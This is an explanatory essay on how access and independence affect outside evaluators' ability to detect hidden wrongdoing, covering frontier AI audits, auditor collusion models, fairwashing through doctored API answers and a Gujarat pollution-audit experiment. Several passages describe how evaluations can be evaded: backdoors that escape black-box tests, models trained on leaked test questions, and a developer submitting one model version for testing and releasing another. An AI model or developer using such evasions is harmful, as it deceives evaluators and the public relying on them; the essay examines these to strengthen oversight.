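# Access and independence in outside evaluation: which arrangement best detects hidden wrongdoing

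## What access and independence mean, and how detection is measured

In an outside evaluation, a person or body that does not belong to an organisation examines its conduct or products. Financial auditors examine company accounts, inspectors examine factories and nuclear plants, and a small group of firms, non-profits and government institutes now examines frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. These evaluators look for different things, such as false accounts, illegal emissions, or a dangerous capability that a developer has missed or kept quiet about. Nearly all of them are hindered because the party that holds the evidence of wrongdoing usually decides who may see it.

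*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers who let outsiders see non-public information negotiate the terms individually, that the public rarely sees those terms, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A developer can therefore give an evaluator good access and, in the same contract, gain a say over what the evaluator discloses. An evaluator that refuses such a contract can publish what it likes, but it has to work from what is visible from outside the company.

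### Access

Access is what an evaluator may see, query or change. For AI models, most of the vocabulary comes from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (its internal activity while it handles an input), and can fine-tune it, which means retraining it on new material. Grey-box access is anything in between. Contextual information, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, covers how the model was developed and how people use it, including source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

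*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about the model, and time as separate. Its black-box category is broader than the name suggests and can include the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before an answer), a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and the ability to turn the filters that screen inputs and outputs on or off. The paper classes ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues require something close to white-box access for it. A reader therefore cannot learn much from the label "grey-box" alone and has to check what the evaluator could do.

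In the same taxonomy, information covers training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures, and a company may disclose each at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level. For internal evaluations, minimal disclosure means the evaluator receives assertions, perhaps only a yes or a no. OpenAI, for example, told METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assertion is only as reliable as the company making it, so it is of little use to an evaluator who suspects concealment. At the comprehensive level, the evaluator reads the full internal reports and the transcripts of staff trying to make the model misbehave.

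Access also includes time. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, and tend to find only the obvious faults. More of one kind of access does not reliably make up for a lack of another. Extensive documentation helps little if nobody has time to read it. A backdoor (a hidden trigger for behaviour that the model otherwise never shows) can escape black-box testing even when the evaluator has the whole training set, which is one of the arguments for white-box audits.

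That taxonomy has no category for conversation with staff. Brundage and colleagues include it, along with meeting notes, decision logs and records of how a company used its computing power, because some matters are not well documented and an auditor can investigate them only by asking. Conversation may be the most important form of access for detecting wrongdoing, as opposed to honest error, because people seldom write down what they are hiding.

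### Independence

An evaluator is independent to the extent that the party it examines lacks power over it. The accounting profession has often described independence as a matter of judgement instead. Srivastava cites the Independence Standards Board, which in 2000 defined independence risk as the risk that threats compromise an auditor's ability to make unbiased decisions. One can observe who controls an evaluator's selection, pay, scope, staffing and publication, but nobody can directly observe its ability to make unbiased decisions.

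A company that selects its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Its control over pay influences the auditor more gradually. Most standards forbid a fee that depends on the result, but the auditor still has a reason to please the client to keep next year's contract. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained this influence in 1981, and Simunic and Stein (1986) review her explanation in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. An auditor learns a client's books in the first year, which makes later audits cheaper to perform. Rival firms therefore bid below cost to win the client, and the winner recovers its loss from later fees, which the client can take away by changing auditors. However, an auditor caught cheating for one client may lose all its others, so a large firm has more to lose by cheating. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant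 learning curve in auditing. Their objection weakens DeAngelo's explanation more than her conclusion, since a client has leverage whenever future fees exceed costs, whatever the reason.

Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under such a limit, because there are so few frontier developers. Independent staffing is also difficult, because many of the people competent to audit these companies own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen the inquiry as it proceeds, since a company can technically satisfy a narrow test and leave the real risk unexamined. They accept redaction of sensitive passages in published reports, provided that the board sees the full report and an arbitrator settles disputes. The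 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that third parties can add "methodological independence". That phrase appears to refer to how an evaluator tests, so an evaluator could have it in full while the company still decided what the public may read.

Access and independence can vary separately, and examples exist of all four combinations. A company's financial auditor has high access but weak independence, because it sees the ledgers but is paid by the client. US courts expect the auditor not to let this influence its work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, whose title suggests doubt that auditors can meet this standard, quotes Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote in 1984 of "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client". A company's own internal reviewers, who are not outside evaluators,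 have even more access and even less independence. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, says they have better access to the relevant material but warns that they may be more forgiving.

The news organisation ProPublica had little access but high independence when it studied COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It worked from outside the system and owed the developer nothing. Inspectors at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal to check the work of audit firms, have both high access and high independence. According to Aobdia, they are all experienced former auditors who put significant effort into each inspection, and the inspected firm does not hire them. Access and independence are both low when an evaluator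 tests an AI model before release, has only a few days, can only query the model, and works under a contract that gives the developer control over publication. Such a test may still find faults that the developer would be glad to hear about, but it is poorly suited to finding anything the developer would rather hide.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and state what auditors could detect at each. At the first level, auditors largely take the company's word and cannot detect intentional concealment. At the second, they examine direct evidence over months and should detect cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice, but not a training run that the company never disclosed. At the third, they should detect most concealment, and at the fourth, deliberate deception by a well-resourced company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered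 the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. Their claims about detection are expert judgements, not measured rates. Higher levels also combine deeper access with greater independence (at the third level, someone other than the audited company must pay), so the scale cannot show which of the two improves detection.

### DeAngelo's formula

A definition from financial auditing helps to pull them apart. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. As a formula:

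P(reported) = P(found) × P(disclosed, given found)

Access mainly affects whether an auditor discovers a breach, and independence mainly affects whether the auditor reports it. DeAngelo's measure is "market assessed", so it reflects what investors believe about an auditor. Comparing how much different arrangements detect requires the actual probability of discovery and reporting, which can be higher or lower than the auditor's reputation suggests.

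The following numbers are invented, to show how the factors combine.

| Arrangement | P(found) | P(disclosed, given found) | P(reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider whom the company can silence | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Outsider with little access | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Both, without influence on each other | | | about 0.38 |
| Insider free to publish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The insider finds four times as much as the outsider but reports only slightly more. With these figures, it keeps its lead as long as it discloses at least 24 per cent of what it finds. The figure for both together, about 0.38, is one minus the chance that both fail (0.76 × 0.81, or about 0.62), assuming that they fail for unrelated reasons. The total would stay at 0.24 if the outsider reported only what the insider would have reported anyway, and would reach 0.43 if they never reported the same wrongdoing.

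The last row looks best, but it assumes that the second factor can rise without lowering the first, which may well be false. A company that expects its evaluator to publish may show it less. If P(found) fell from 0.80 to about 0.27, the freedom to publish would bring no gain, because 0.27 × 0.9 is again 0.24. NTIA reports a similar concern from the software industry's trade group, which argued that requiring firms to publish internal assessments would make them examine themselves less thoroughly. The group has an obvious interest in saying so, and it was discussing self-assessment, but the same incentive exists wherever an outsider's access depends on the company's goodwill. Economists have also studied the problem behind the low 0.30 in the first row, modeling an informed monitor's silence as collusion.

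### Why detection rates are hard to measure

The detection rate is the share of actual violations that an evaluator finds and reports. Reported violations can be counted, but the total also includes unrecorded violations that nobody found. An inspectorate that reports 30 violations in a year has a detection rate of 75 per cent if 40 occurred and 10 per cent if 300 occurred, and nobody can tell from its annual report which is true.

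Two measures of US audit quality give very different results. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) looks at misstatement rates and concludes that audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate. It estimates the market value lost around the disclosure of material restatements at about 0.025 per cent of annual average market value. The chair of the PCAOB, however, described a deficiency rate of 46 per cent in its inspections as "unacceptably high". Both can be right, because a careless audit of accurate accounts leaves no misstatement behind. But restatements correct only the errors that somebody eventually noticed, so some of the apparent accuracy may be due to undiscovered misstatements, and restatement data cannot show how much.

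Part of the problem is that people define audit quality differently. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name DeAngelo's definition as one of the two most cited. The other, from DeFond and Zhang in 2014, is "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". A study that measures audit quality by the final accounts will give a mediocre auditor credit for accounts that are good because the client was scrupulous.

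False alarms also matter, because an inspector who accuses everybody detects every violation but is useless. When violations are rare, even a modest rate of false accusation can produce more mistaken reports than correct ones. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, of which 20 cheat, an evaluator that catches 80 per cent of the cheats and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of the rest will make 16 correct reports and 49 mistaken ones. Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce both missed violations and false alarms, since evaluators with more time and context can rerun doubtful tests.

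Sometimes the parties disagree about whether a report is a false alarm. ProPublica found that COMPAS risk scores wrongly predicted reoffending at a higher rate for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores met another standard of fairness, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk whatever the defendant's race. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) shows that an auditing tool can confirm either side's claim, depending on which definition of fairness it is given. The two sides needed to agree on what counted as a violation, and more access would not have settled that.

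Deterrence also distorts the count of reported violations. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who anticipate independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. If so, a good evaluator will have fewer violations to find. Suppose one inspector's visits cut violations from 100 to 40, and it reports 20 of those 40. Another inspector deters no violations and reports 25 of the 100. The second reports more violations, but it detects only 25% of them, compared with 50% for the first, and 60 more violations occur. The violations that remain despite deterrence are also likely to be better hidden, so an inspector's detection rate could fall even as it prevents more violations.

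Two kinds of study avoid the problem of not knowing how many violations exist. In one, researchers plant the violations themselves. In an auditing game, for instance, one team trains a fault into an AI model and another tries to find it, so the organisers know exactly what there was to find. If they include some models without a fault, they can also count false alarms. But a planted fault is someone's guess at what a real one looks like. These games also mostly measure P(found), because a team in an experiment has no client to lose by reporting what it finds.

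In the other kind, a second party, independent of both the evaluator and the examined organisation, measures the same thing again. The first evaluator worked under its ordinary pressures, so the gap between its report and the second measurement includes both what it missed and what it saw but left out. PCAOB inspections partly fit this description. Aobdia argues that their findings are not confounded by how good the client's accounts were to begin with, because the inspectors judge only whether the audit team did its job. But the inspections grade the auditor's work, and a poor grade does not establish that a violation went unreported. Measuring the violations themselves again comes closer to giving a detection rate, provided that the researchers sample at random and that conditions have not changed between the two visits.

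## Economic models of informed and independent monitors

DeAngelo's formula takes as given the chance that an auditor discloses what it found. Economic models of collusion derive that chance from what the auditor and the examined party would each gain from silence. But an examined party can also doctor the evidence before an honest auditor sees it, or refuse access and leave outsiders to guess why.

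### Bribes and hidden findings

Jean Tirole's 1986 model has a principal (such as a firm's shareholders), an agent (such as its manager) and a supervisor whom the principal hires to watch the agent. *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (Suzuki, 2011) works through a simple version. The manager knows how able he is but the shareholders do not, so an able manager can pass for a less able one, accept an easier profit target and meet it with little effort. Economists call his gain an information rent, and he loses it if the shareholders learn how able he is.

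The supervisor obtains proof of the manager's ability with probability p and otherwise learns nothing. It can hide the proof but cannot forge any, so these models exclude false accusations and have nothing to say about false alarms. Once the supervisor has proof, the manager will pay up to his whole rent to suppress it. Secret payments are awkward to make, however, and each pound the manager pays is worth only k pounds to the supervisor, where k is at most 1. The shareholders can therefore buy an honest report with a reward that satisfies:

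reward ≥ k × rent

A supervisor is worth more to the shareholders when it is well informed (high p) and hard to pay off (low k). This depends on the shareholders keeping to the manager's contract after reading the supervisor's report. Suzuki finds that if they cannot commit to doing so, better information makes the supervisor more expensive to keep honest, and the contract for the less able manager gets worse.

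k is lower for a cash bribe because the bribe has to be concealed. A renewed audit contract is legal and can be offered openly, so k is probably close to 1 for the future fees that DeAngelo described, and the principal would have to offer the auditor nearly the full value of those fees to outbid them.

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models shareholders who can choose between two auditors. The internal auditor costs nothing but may collude with the manager. The external auditor costs money and, by assumption, never colludes. The model contrasts the two on cost and honesty. It is Suzuki who argues that insiders have better information, pointing to Japanese company auditors, who see a great deal but whose independence people often doubt. Kofman and Lawarrée conclude that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.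 Under the best contract, shareholders may send the external auditor at random.

In an invented example, a manager has committed a breach and will lose 100 if anyone reports it. The internal auditor has found the breach and would earn 20 for reporting it. The manager gains from a bribe that costs less than 100, and the auditor gains from one worth more than 20, so if k is 1, any bribe between 20 and 100 benefits both.

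Now suppose that when the internal auditor reports nothing, the shareholders send an external auditor half the time, and that the external auditor finds half of all breaches. A cover-up then has a one in four chance of exposure. If it is exposed, the manager loses the 100 anyway and the internal auditor pays a penalty of 300. Silence is therefore worth only 75 to the manager, while the internal auditor wants 95 for it (the lost 20 plus a quarter of 300).

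| Arrangement | Most the manager will pay | Least the auditor will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor alone, reward 20 | 100 | 20 | Bribe |
| Internal auditor alone, reward 100 | 100 | 100 | Report, if a tie favours honesty |
| Reward 20, external check half the time | 75 | 95 | Report |
| Same check, manager's penalty raised to 200 | 150 | 95 | Bribe |

The last row illustrates the 1993 paper's result that a harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe he can offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. A regulator that doubles the fine for a violation without changing anything for the auditors may therefore receive fewer reports.

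Suppose also that the shareholders collect the 100, that an external audit costs them 30, and that the internal auditor finds 80 per cent of breaches. The external auditor alone recovers 50 per breach on average, so it pays for itself only if more than 60 per cent of managers are in breach. With a reward of 100, the internal auditor alone earns the shareholders nothing, because the reward equals the amount recovered. If k were 0.2 or less, the ordinary reward of 20 would be enough to keep the internal auditor honest, and nobody would need to check it. Using the external auditor to check the internal one pays for itself once about 19 per cent of managers are in breach. Below that, the shareholders lose money, though a regulator concerned about harm to the public might still want the check.

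With 20 breaches among 100 managers, the internal auditor in this case reports 16 and the external auditor finds one more. Counting only the external auditor's own findings would credit it with one breach, although the other 16 would have stayed hidden without it. A weakness of the calculation is that the penalty of 300 also falls on an internal auditor that honestly missed the breach, unless somebody can tell a miss from a cover-up.

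*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) covers the case where no incorruptible auditor exists. The principal sends two bribable supervisors at the same time. Both see the truth perfectly, so if their reports differ, one of them has lied. The principal rewards the truthful one and punishes the liar. Suppose the manager has 100 at stake, and so can afford to bribe each supervisor with 50, while the reward and the punishment are both 60. Each supervisor then does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. If the other lies, exposing the lie earns 60 and joining in earns 50. If the other tells the truth, honesty earns nothing, but lying loses 10, because the punishment of 60 exceeds the bribe of 50.

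The scheme fails if the supervisors can talk to each other, and collusion becomes more likely if they meet repeatedly. Kofman and Lawarrée think it reasonable to assume that supervisors cannot communicate when the principal has a very large pool of them, as a government or a large corporation may. The organisations that test frontier AI models are too few to form such a pool. Two supervisors also cost twice as much as one. Sending the second only some of the time costs less, but it does not prevent collusion if supervisors always know, or never know, whether they are first or second. It does prevent collusion if the principal sometimes tells the second supervisor that they are second and the manager cannot tell whether they know. A second supervisor who knows that the first took a bribe can collect a reward for exposing it, and so demands a larger bribe than the manager can profitably offer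 after already paying the first.

Preventing all collusion may cost more than it is worth. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), the shareholders do not know which auditors are honest, so they have to reward all of them for refusing bribes. Suppose that 90 of 100 auditors would report a breach for 20 and the other ten only for 100. Raising every reward to 100 costs an extra 7,200 for the honest 90 and yields ten more reports, each with a reward that uses up the whole penalty. The shareholders would do better to tolerate collusion by the ten, provided that managers do not start to count on finding a dishonest auditor.

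A manager can also pay a supervisor not to look for wrongdoing. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from an agreement to misreport a finding. They show that the principal can ignore payments not to look under some conditions, such as when supervision costs little and is likely to turn something up. In DeAngelo's terms, these payments mean that weak independence can lower the chance of discovery, which access is supposed to protect. They also leave no suppressed finding for a later investigator to uncover.

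The value of frequent audits depends on what a dishonest auditor can do with the evidence. Kessler (2004) finds in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* that audit frequency is irrelevant if the auditor is honest, or if it colludes but can only conceal evidence. If the auditor can forge evidence, the principal benefits from both frequent and accurate audits.

### Doctored evidence

In these models, the auditor learns the truth and decides whether to report it. But a company that supplies the evidence can mislead an honest auditor by falsifying it, which is cheaper than paying a bribe. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for online platforms that answer auditors through an API, a programming interface that the platform runs.

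Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform's decision model treats women fairly. It submits a list of cases through the API and checks whether the approval rate for women is at least 80 per cent of the rate for men. The platform knows the cases and the test. If its real model would fail, the platform can answer from a substitute model that passes, a practice known as fairwashing. The auditor sees only the answers, so it cannot tell a consistent set of doctored answers from an honest set from a fair platform, and sending more queries through the same API does not help.

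Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such a platform with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Women received the favourable prediction at 24 per cent of the men's rate. The simulated platform passed the test after it changed 32 per cent of the women's unfavourable answers. Similarly, a hypothetical platform that approves 50 of 100 men and 12 of 100 women needs 40 approvals for women to pass, so it must reverse 28 of its 88 refusals, or about 32 per cent. The paper also offers a general formula for this threshold, but as printed it gives a negative rate for any positive margin of error. The simulation is therefore a better guide than the formula or the guarantee based on it.

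The remedy is a second source of data that the platform does not control, and the public user interface is an obvious candidate. A single mismatch is suspicious if records from the two sources correspond exactly, but often they do not. The API may have a field for gender while the public form has only a name, so the auditor has to guess the gender. In the simulation, a rule based on the endings of French first names was correct 94.2 per cent of the time. Even an honest platform would therefore produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, and the auditor should accuse the platform only when there are too many mismatches for bad guesses to explain.

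With 127 such comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70 per cent of the time and wrongly accused an honest platform about 5 per cent of the time. Using about 340 comparisons raised detection to 100 per cent but left fewer queries for measuring fairness. These rates come from a simulation, because the researchers had no access to a real regulator's API.

They also depend on two conditions. First, the auditor must learn its error rate from a source such as a census, never from the platform. If the platform persuaded the auditor that names mislead much more often than they do, it could pass off its doctored answers as bad guesses, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the check would then be worthless. They compare this condition to the rule of auditor independence in finance. Second, the platform must be unable to recognise the auditor on the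 public interface, or it can doctor the answers there too. Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by changing their network addresses and imitating ordinary users.

Researchers have found mismatches of this kind. Data from TikTok's API did not match its public interface during the 2024 European Parliament elections, and researchers also found inconsistencies between Meta's advertising data and what users saw. Facebook once gave researchers a flawed dataset. None of these cases establishes intent. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say that any discrepancy between two sources that should be identical would signal intentional manipulation, but this seems too strong because software faults also produce discrepancies.

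An AI chatbot can behave differently from its API without any deceit. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the behaviour of public chatbots using the controls their APIs expose. Chatbots have extra layers between the model and the user, which choose a model for each request, retrieve documents, personalise the reply or edit it afterwards. An outsider can establish that the chatbot and the API behave differently, but needs access to these layers to find out which one is responsible. Independent comparison is therefore good at raising suspicion, but inside access is often necessary to determine whether the suspicion is justified.

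Information also leaks from the evaluator to the company being evaluated. The platform in the fairwashing model can cheat because it knows the test, and an AI developer that runs the API can record every question an evaluator sends. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that recorded questions may end up in the training data of a later model, which will then do well on the test without the general ability the test is supposed to measure. Even if the questions stay secret, a developer that knows how the evaluator scores a model can build the model to suit the score. Some tests, for example in cybersecurity, also contain dangerous material. Partly because of concern about leaks, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and not on the fully private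 ones.

Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem because each side needs information that the other has reason to withhold. They find that existing arrangements rarely consider the evaluator's privacy, and explore cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect both sides. Keeping test questions private makes them harder to prepare for, but a developer could still submit one version of a model for testing and release another. Outsiders could check for this if each version had an identifier they could trust, which need not reveal anything about how the model works.

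### What a verdict or a refusal tells the reader

When an evaluator keeps its tests private, the public has to trust a result that nobody else can reproduce. In notes on third-party risk assessment published on the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for reports whose conclusions rely on facts they do not state, as when an evaluator writes that "based on private facts, things look ok". He says that he means no criticism by the term and expects to find a better one. It does not cover a report that states a fact readers cannot check, because they can still follow the reasoning from that fact to the conclusion. The unstated facts may be the company's secrets, as he says is the case in METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, or the evaluator's own, as in METR's tests for dangerous capabilities.

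The value of a clean verdict depends on whether the evaluator would have reported a fault if it had found one. Suppose the invented evaluators from DeAngelo's formula examine 100 companies, 20 of which hide a serious fault. The insider who is free to publish reports 72 per cent of the faults and clears about 86 companies, of which 6.5 per cent have a fault. The insider whom the company can silence reports only 24 per cent of the faults, and 16 per cent of the companies it clears have one. Of the companies cleared by the outsider with little access, 17 per cent have a fault. The risk before any verdict was 20 per cent, so a clean verdict from the silenced insider lowers it by about 4 percentage points, little more than the 3 points for the outsider. An adverse verdict from either would be strong evidence of a fault, since the example assumes no false alarms.

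A reader who does not know the publication terms cannot tell a verdict worth 6.5 per cent from one worth 16. A report that states its facts lets readers see what the evaluator examined and whether the conclusion follows, but not what the company removed. Shlegeris also suspects that in the period of greatest risk, third parties should produce only a small part of the relevant facts and companies should report the rest. He regards producing facts and analysing them as different skills that need not belong in one organisation. The fairwashing result suggests a limit to that division of labour. Even an able and independent analyst's conclusion can be no better than the company's data, unless somebody else checks at least a sample of the data.

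Evaluators that a company refuses to admit can either give it the score they think most likely or mark it down for the refusal. Shlegeris notes that if they give the most likely score, any company doing surprisingly badly is better off disclosing nothing. If they assume the worst, their scores no longer reflect what they believe, and the company can tell its staff and others with inside knowledge that the evaluator has no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI developers, initially gave Google a poor score for security because it had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible or usable. Shlegeris thinks assessments that assume the worst may still be worth attempting.

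Economists have a theoretical argument for assuming the worst about companies that withhold information. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove it but cannot lie about it. Suppose that companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If all of them stay silent, the public assumes an average of 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing its score. The average of those still silent then falls to 25, so every company above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the company with the lowest score has nothing to gain from publishing, and the public can treat silence as proof of a bad score.

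The argument requires that proof costs nothing, that the public knows the company has the information, that the company cannot fake it, and that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. If one of these conditions fails, silence becomes much less informative. For example, if half the companies have never run the test and cannot prove that they have not, a company with a bad result can hide among them. With the same even spread of scores, tested companies that score below about 41 stay silent, and the public rates every silent company at about 41. If all companies have a result but publishing it costs the equivalent of 10 points, those that score below 20 stay silent, and the public rates each of them at 10, the average score of the group.

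Both failures are plausible for AI developers. Bucknall and colleagues list innocent reasons to withhold information, including the risk of theft, personal data law and the risk that details of a safeguard will help people get around it. They also list less innocent reasons, such as defending against copyright claims. A developer may also refuse a test before it knows how its model would do, so others can infer at most what the developer fears from the refusal.

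How much a refusal should count against a company therefore depends on what it refused to share. Refusing to hand over model weights should count for little, because even a very safe company would worry about theft. Refusing to show a finished internal report to an evaluator bound to confidentiality is more suspicious, since the information exists and is easy to share. An evaluator can publish its best estimate and list what it asked for and did not get, so that readers can decide how much to adjust the estimate. Ranking companies against each other puts more pressure on them, but Shlegeris warns that it also gives them more to lose by sharing private information. He says METR's Frontier Risk Report deliberately makes companies hard to compare and leaves some information unattributed. That may persuade a company with something embarrassing to disclose to take part, but readers then cannot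 hold the finding against that company.

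## Field experiments on auditors in Gujarat and Indonesia

The collusion models predict that auditors will report more of what they find once the examined party can no longer reward their silence. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this prediction at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They worked for two years with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, and compared the auditors' reports with measurements that a second team took at the same factories.

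### Auditors whom the factory did not choose

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the ordinary system, the plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the waste water and boiler smoke, and send their results to the plant and the regulator. A firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off an auditor who files a false report. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), and the plants that disclosed a price had paid 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

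The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. In the reformed system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, which Duflo and colleagues call back-checks, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

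The researchers also used the back-checks to measure true pollution levels. Near the end of the second year, the same colleges sampled plants in both groups. Auditors in the old system did not know they might be checked, and the regulator never saw those results. The researchers could then compare the auditor's reading with the back-checkers' reading for the same pollutant at the same outlet. The table below converts their compliance estimates into violation rates.

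| Readings above the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| According to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Auditors in the old system reported about 35 violations for every 100 that the back-checks found, and auditors in the reformed system reported about 86. These figures are upper bounds on the detection rates, because they include violations that auditors reported even where the back-check put the reading within the limit.

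The old system did worst on particulates in boiler smoke, where 59 per cent of back-checks but only 7 per cent of auditors' readings exceeded the limit. Auditors put 73 per cent of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, a band that contained only 19 per cent of back-checks. The researchers suspect that readings just under the limit attract less attention than very low ones. The reform reduced but did not end fabrication, since auditors still put 39 per cent of their readings in that band, against 14 per cent of back-checks.

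Preparation by the plants cannot explain most of the false reporting. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution-control equipment for the day, and even an honest auditor might then report less pollution than an unannounced back-check found. But plants in the reformed system also knew when the auditor was coming, and their audit reports almost matched the back-checks.

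The same audit firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone might check their work, so the quality of the auditors who volunteered for the reformed system cannot explain the difference either. Nine of the 42 firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 of 34 did so in the second. A given firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system than at the other plants it audited.

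The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties if their pollution was reported accurately. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was below one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it exceeded ten times the limit.

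The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. It is partly due to extreme readings at a few plants in the old system, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had a history of violations. The survey has the advantage of covering plants that filed no audit, and about 30 per cent of plants failed to file one each year. Better auditors cannot report violations at a plant that never submits a report, and the worst polluters have the strongest reason not to submit one.

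### Why the reforms cannot be separated

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each part on its own. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or bonuses. The researchers also expected some parts to fail alone. Auditors could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work. Back-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of sampling would still have a reason to skip it.

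The bonuses began in the second year, when reported pollution at plants in the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that paying for accuracy had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could have caused the rise. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped. Late in the experiment, auditors in the old system reported more accurately if one of their plants had recently been back-checked.

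Higher pay alone probably did little to make auditors more accurate. The reform raised the average fee by about 21,000 rupees, but an auditor who had previously taken no samples had to spend about 26,000 more to do the job honestly. On average, honest work after the reform was less profitable than inventing numbers before it, so the auditors must have had some other reason to be accurate, such as fear of losing their place in the scheme.

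In DeAngelo's terms, the reform probably made auditors more likely both to discover violations and to disclose them. An auditor who takes no samples cannot discover a violation, even if the rules allow sampling. A fee that covers a favourable report but not the sampling has much the same effect as paying the auditor not to look, which Bac and Kucuksenel modelled. Some of the apparent gain in honesty may therefore reflect greater effort, as auditors began to use access they had always had.

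The results persuaded the regulator, which adopted random assignment and double-checking for Gujarat's environmental auditors on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. Central payment and bonuses for accuracy do not appear in 3ie's summary of the new rules. Because the rules cover the whole state, there is no comparison group, so their adoption is not a second test. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. They also suggest that auditors may need assignments of more than a year where it takes time to learn a client's books, as in finance, which is one reason observational studies of repeat auditors matter.

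### More inspections, but at the wrong plants

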